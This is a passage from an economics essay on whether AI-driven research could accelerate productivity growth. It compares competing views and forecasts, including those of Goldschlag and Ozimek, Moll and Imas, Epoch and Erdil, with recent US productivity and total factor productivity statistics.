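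Under the population view, growth has almost no chance of accelerating without AI. Even if births rose sharply next year, the children would not start doing research until the 2050s, and they would add to growth only slowly. When growth accelerates again therefore depends on when machines can replace people. Replacing researchers alone would probably not be enough, for the reasons given in the last section, so a forecaster who holds this view should pay more attention to robots and factories than to AI's results in mathematics.

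### If ideas were never the bottleneck

On the third view, growth might hardly change even if AI researchers succeed completely. Goldschlag and Ozimek make the clearest version of this argument in a response, published by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), to a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses".

They point out that the United States has already tried adding researchers. The share of inventors in the workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth was weak. If Bloom and colleagues are right that each researcher achieves less, the remedy is to add even more researchers, which AI can do. But if Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues are right that ideas are still plentiful and useful to firms, something common to all firms must be holding growth down, and more geniuses would not remove it.

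Besides the slower spread of ideas between firms, Goldschlag and Ozimek suggest two other possible causes. One is that the labour supply has grown more slowly since the 1970s, which Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin found to be an important reason Americans start fewer companies. The other is that large firms use political influence to protect themselves. Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti found that market leaders are much more likely than other firms to have political connections, and much less likely to innovate.

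Whether these drags could stop an AI boom depends on how they work. If they subtract a percentage point or two from growth each year no matter how many ideas there are, a large enough surge of ideas would outweigh them. But if they limit how much growth each idea brings, by keeping it inside the firm that found it, they would also reduce the growth from the surge.

Fort and colleagues' own estimates fit the first possibility better. In their most recent period, sales per worker grew 3.7 points faster at firms whose patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster over five years. If AI made every firm's patent stock grow 100 points faster, the same relationship would add 37 points to growth in sales per worker over five years, or more than 6% a year, which would be a boom even with the drags.

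The calculation is too generous, though, because it applies a comparison between firms to the whole economy. Part of an inventive firm's gain comes from taking business from its rivals, and that part would cancel out if every firm became more inventive. The estimate also comes from much smaller differences in patenting, and nobody knows how far it would hold for a surge like this.

Goldschlag and Ozimek claim only that many more ideas might not automatically bring a productivity boom. They accept that AI could raise growth in other ways, such as by making services cheaper to provide. AI might even ease one of the bottlenecks they identify, if founders who can't find staff can use AI workers instead. Their argument is most useful as a warning against treating a forecast of when AI will match human researchers as a forecast of when growth will rise. On this view, the delay between the two depends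 on competition policy, regulation and how quickly ordinary firms change the way they work.

### Forecasts and what they assume about research

Forecasts of growth with AI range from below 2% to 100% a year. Much of the disagreement is about who will do the research and how much it will matter.

Davidson concluded in 2021, before ChatGPT, that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible by 2100, depending on whether AI restores the ideas feedback loop. A colleague, Ajeya Cotra, had put the chance of AI that would make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

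Economists surveyed around that time did not expect this. Davidson reports that on average they forecast growth of 2.1% a year in income per person up to 2100, and that all of them thought it at least 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%. But the survey showed them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and did not mention AI. They mostly assumed that people would go on doing research as they did in the twentieth century.

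Jones made that assumption explicit in 2023, when he warned that growth could slow towards 0.3% a year. He considers AI the most uncertain influence on growth and the one with the greatest potential, but cautions that it may only delay the slowdown by a few decades.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are more optimistic than that but far less so than most people in the AI industry. They consider growth of 4% to 5% a year a reasonable baseline for advanced economies and growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun.

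They recommend that forecasters start by asking how rich people will be in 15 years, and then work out the growth rate. Someone who expects income to double in that time is predicting growth of 4.7% a year. A tenfold rise means 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today. This is good advice, because annual growth of 10% or 15% can sound small.

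Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth would require all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things it automates.
- Firms invest, and someone buys what they produce.
- Cyberattacks using AI don't destroy much of the gain.
- Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

Only the last condition is about research productivity, so a forecaster could believe β is low and still agree with them. Their baseline also needs a lot of research. If income grows by 4.5% a year and people still make the goods, TFP has to grow by about 3%. With β at 3.4, research effort would have to rise about ninefold in 15 years, more than three times as fast as it has grown since the 1930s.

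The last condition is less clearly necessary for a boom. Suppose machines take over 30% of all tasks at almost no cost, and the workers who used to do them move to the other 70%. With enough equipment, output could rise by about 43% without any further inventions. That is 3.6% a year if the change takes ten years, and nearly 20% a year if it takes two.

In the model in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can similarly exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, although growth above 30% takes about 50% to 70%. Epoch's earlier review, *Explosive Growth from AI*, also concludes that automation within less than ten years could bring a short surge in growth even if some tasks still need people. These results depend on how quickly automation happens. Economic history has no example of firms handing over a third of their work in a couple of years, and the first three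 conditions that Moll and Imas list are good reasons to expect it to take longer.

Still, "extremely unlikely" seems too strong for a 15-year period, especially since Moll and Imas call the uncertainty enormous. They have bet money that American income per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033, but the bet is safer than the claim in their essay because it sets a higher growth threshold and covers about half as many years.

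Ege Erdil, who wrote *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* with Besiroglu and now works at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, also reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would make AI better than any human expert, though Erdil says 10% to 20% in the conversation itself.

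Erdil has doubts about research because the evidence seems too weak to be confident that AI can keep improving its own software without more computers. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, puts the chance that it can above 50% and thinks companies will more likely than not fully automate AI research by 2027. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030.

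None of these is a forecast of economic growth. If Erdil's median is right and machines can do all the work in 2040, they will still have to build more machines before output can multiply. Double-digit growth would then be more likely in the 2040s than in the 2030s. An earlier intelligence explosion could shorten this wait, but on the third view it might not do so by much.

Other people in the industry do give figures for growth. Moll and Imas quote Amodei's suggestion of 10% to 15% a year and Leopold Aschenbrenner's of 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for an economy that doubles every year at some point in the 2030s. Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

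Research alone could perhaps produce Amodei's figure, since 15% income growth corresponds to the 200-fold calculation, but it could not produce Douglas's yearly doublings. If people still made the goods, an economy that doubled every year would need TFP growth of about 46% a year. With β at 3.4, research effort would have to rise 31-fold at first and then nearly fivefold every year. AI computing power now grows by about half that yearly factor. Yearly doublings would therefore require machines to take over production too, and to be able to build copies of themselves within about a year.

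### What the latest productivity figures can show

Productivity statistics are the natural place to check whether AI is already raising growth. American output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

Since the end of 2019, output per hour in the United States has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* notes that economists have been discussing a possible revival in productivity growth. But 2.2% is also the average since 1947, so growth has so far only returned to its normal rate.

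We can learn very little from a single quarter's productivity growth. In June, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.3% (*Productivity up 0.3 percent in first quarter 2026*, 2026). It first published 1.4% for the second quarter and later raised this to 2.1%. The third-quarter figure is also preliminary, with a revision due on 8 December. In March, the Bureau even raised its figure for average growth since 2019, from 2.0% to 2.2%, after cutting its estimates of hours worked and adding one more quarter.

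Output per hour is also the wrong measure for judging research, because a boom in building data centres can raise it without any improvement in technology. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour rose by 2.3% in 2025, but TFP outside farming rose by only 0.9%. Its first estimate of TFP growth, in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), was 0.8% and showed growth slowing for the second year in a row.

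Yearly TFP growth also varies widely. In *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a St. Louis Fed data series on FRED, TFP grew 3.9% in 2021, fell 1.1% in 2022, then grew 1.6% in 2023, 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. Average growth was 1.3%, or 0.7% without the 2021 rebound. With this much noise, a jump to 10% would be clear almost at once, but a rise from 1% to 2%, which would be historic if it lasted, could take most of a decade to confirm.

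The low recent figures affect the timetable. If TFP is growing by 0.9% a year rather than 1.5%, growth has further to climb to reach 10%. With β at 3.4, the research effort needed after ten years rises from 200 to about 330 times the present level.

TFP growth figures can't show whether research productivity has risen or fallen, because AI companies have increased their research spending so quickly that TFP growth could double while research productivity kept falling. Weak TFP growth also doesn't refute the claim that AI is speeding up research, because most discoveries take years to affect output.

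The November release also shows that workers received 53.0% of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. This bears on the population view because the share should keep falling if machines are replacing people across the economy. But it can also fall because firms raise prices relative to their costs or because pay temporarily lags behind output, so the record low is only weak evidence that replacement has begun. Hours worked would be a more direct sign, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that they were still 0.2% higher than a year earlier.
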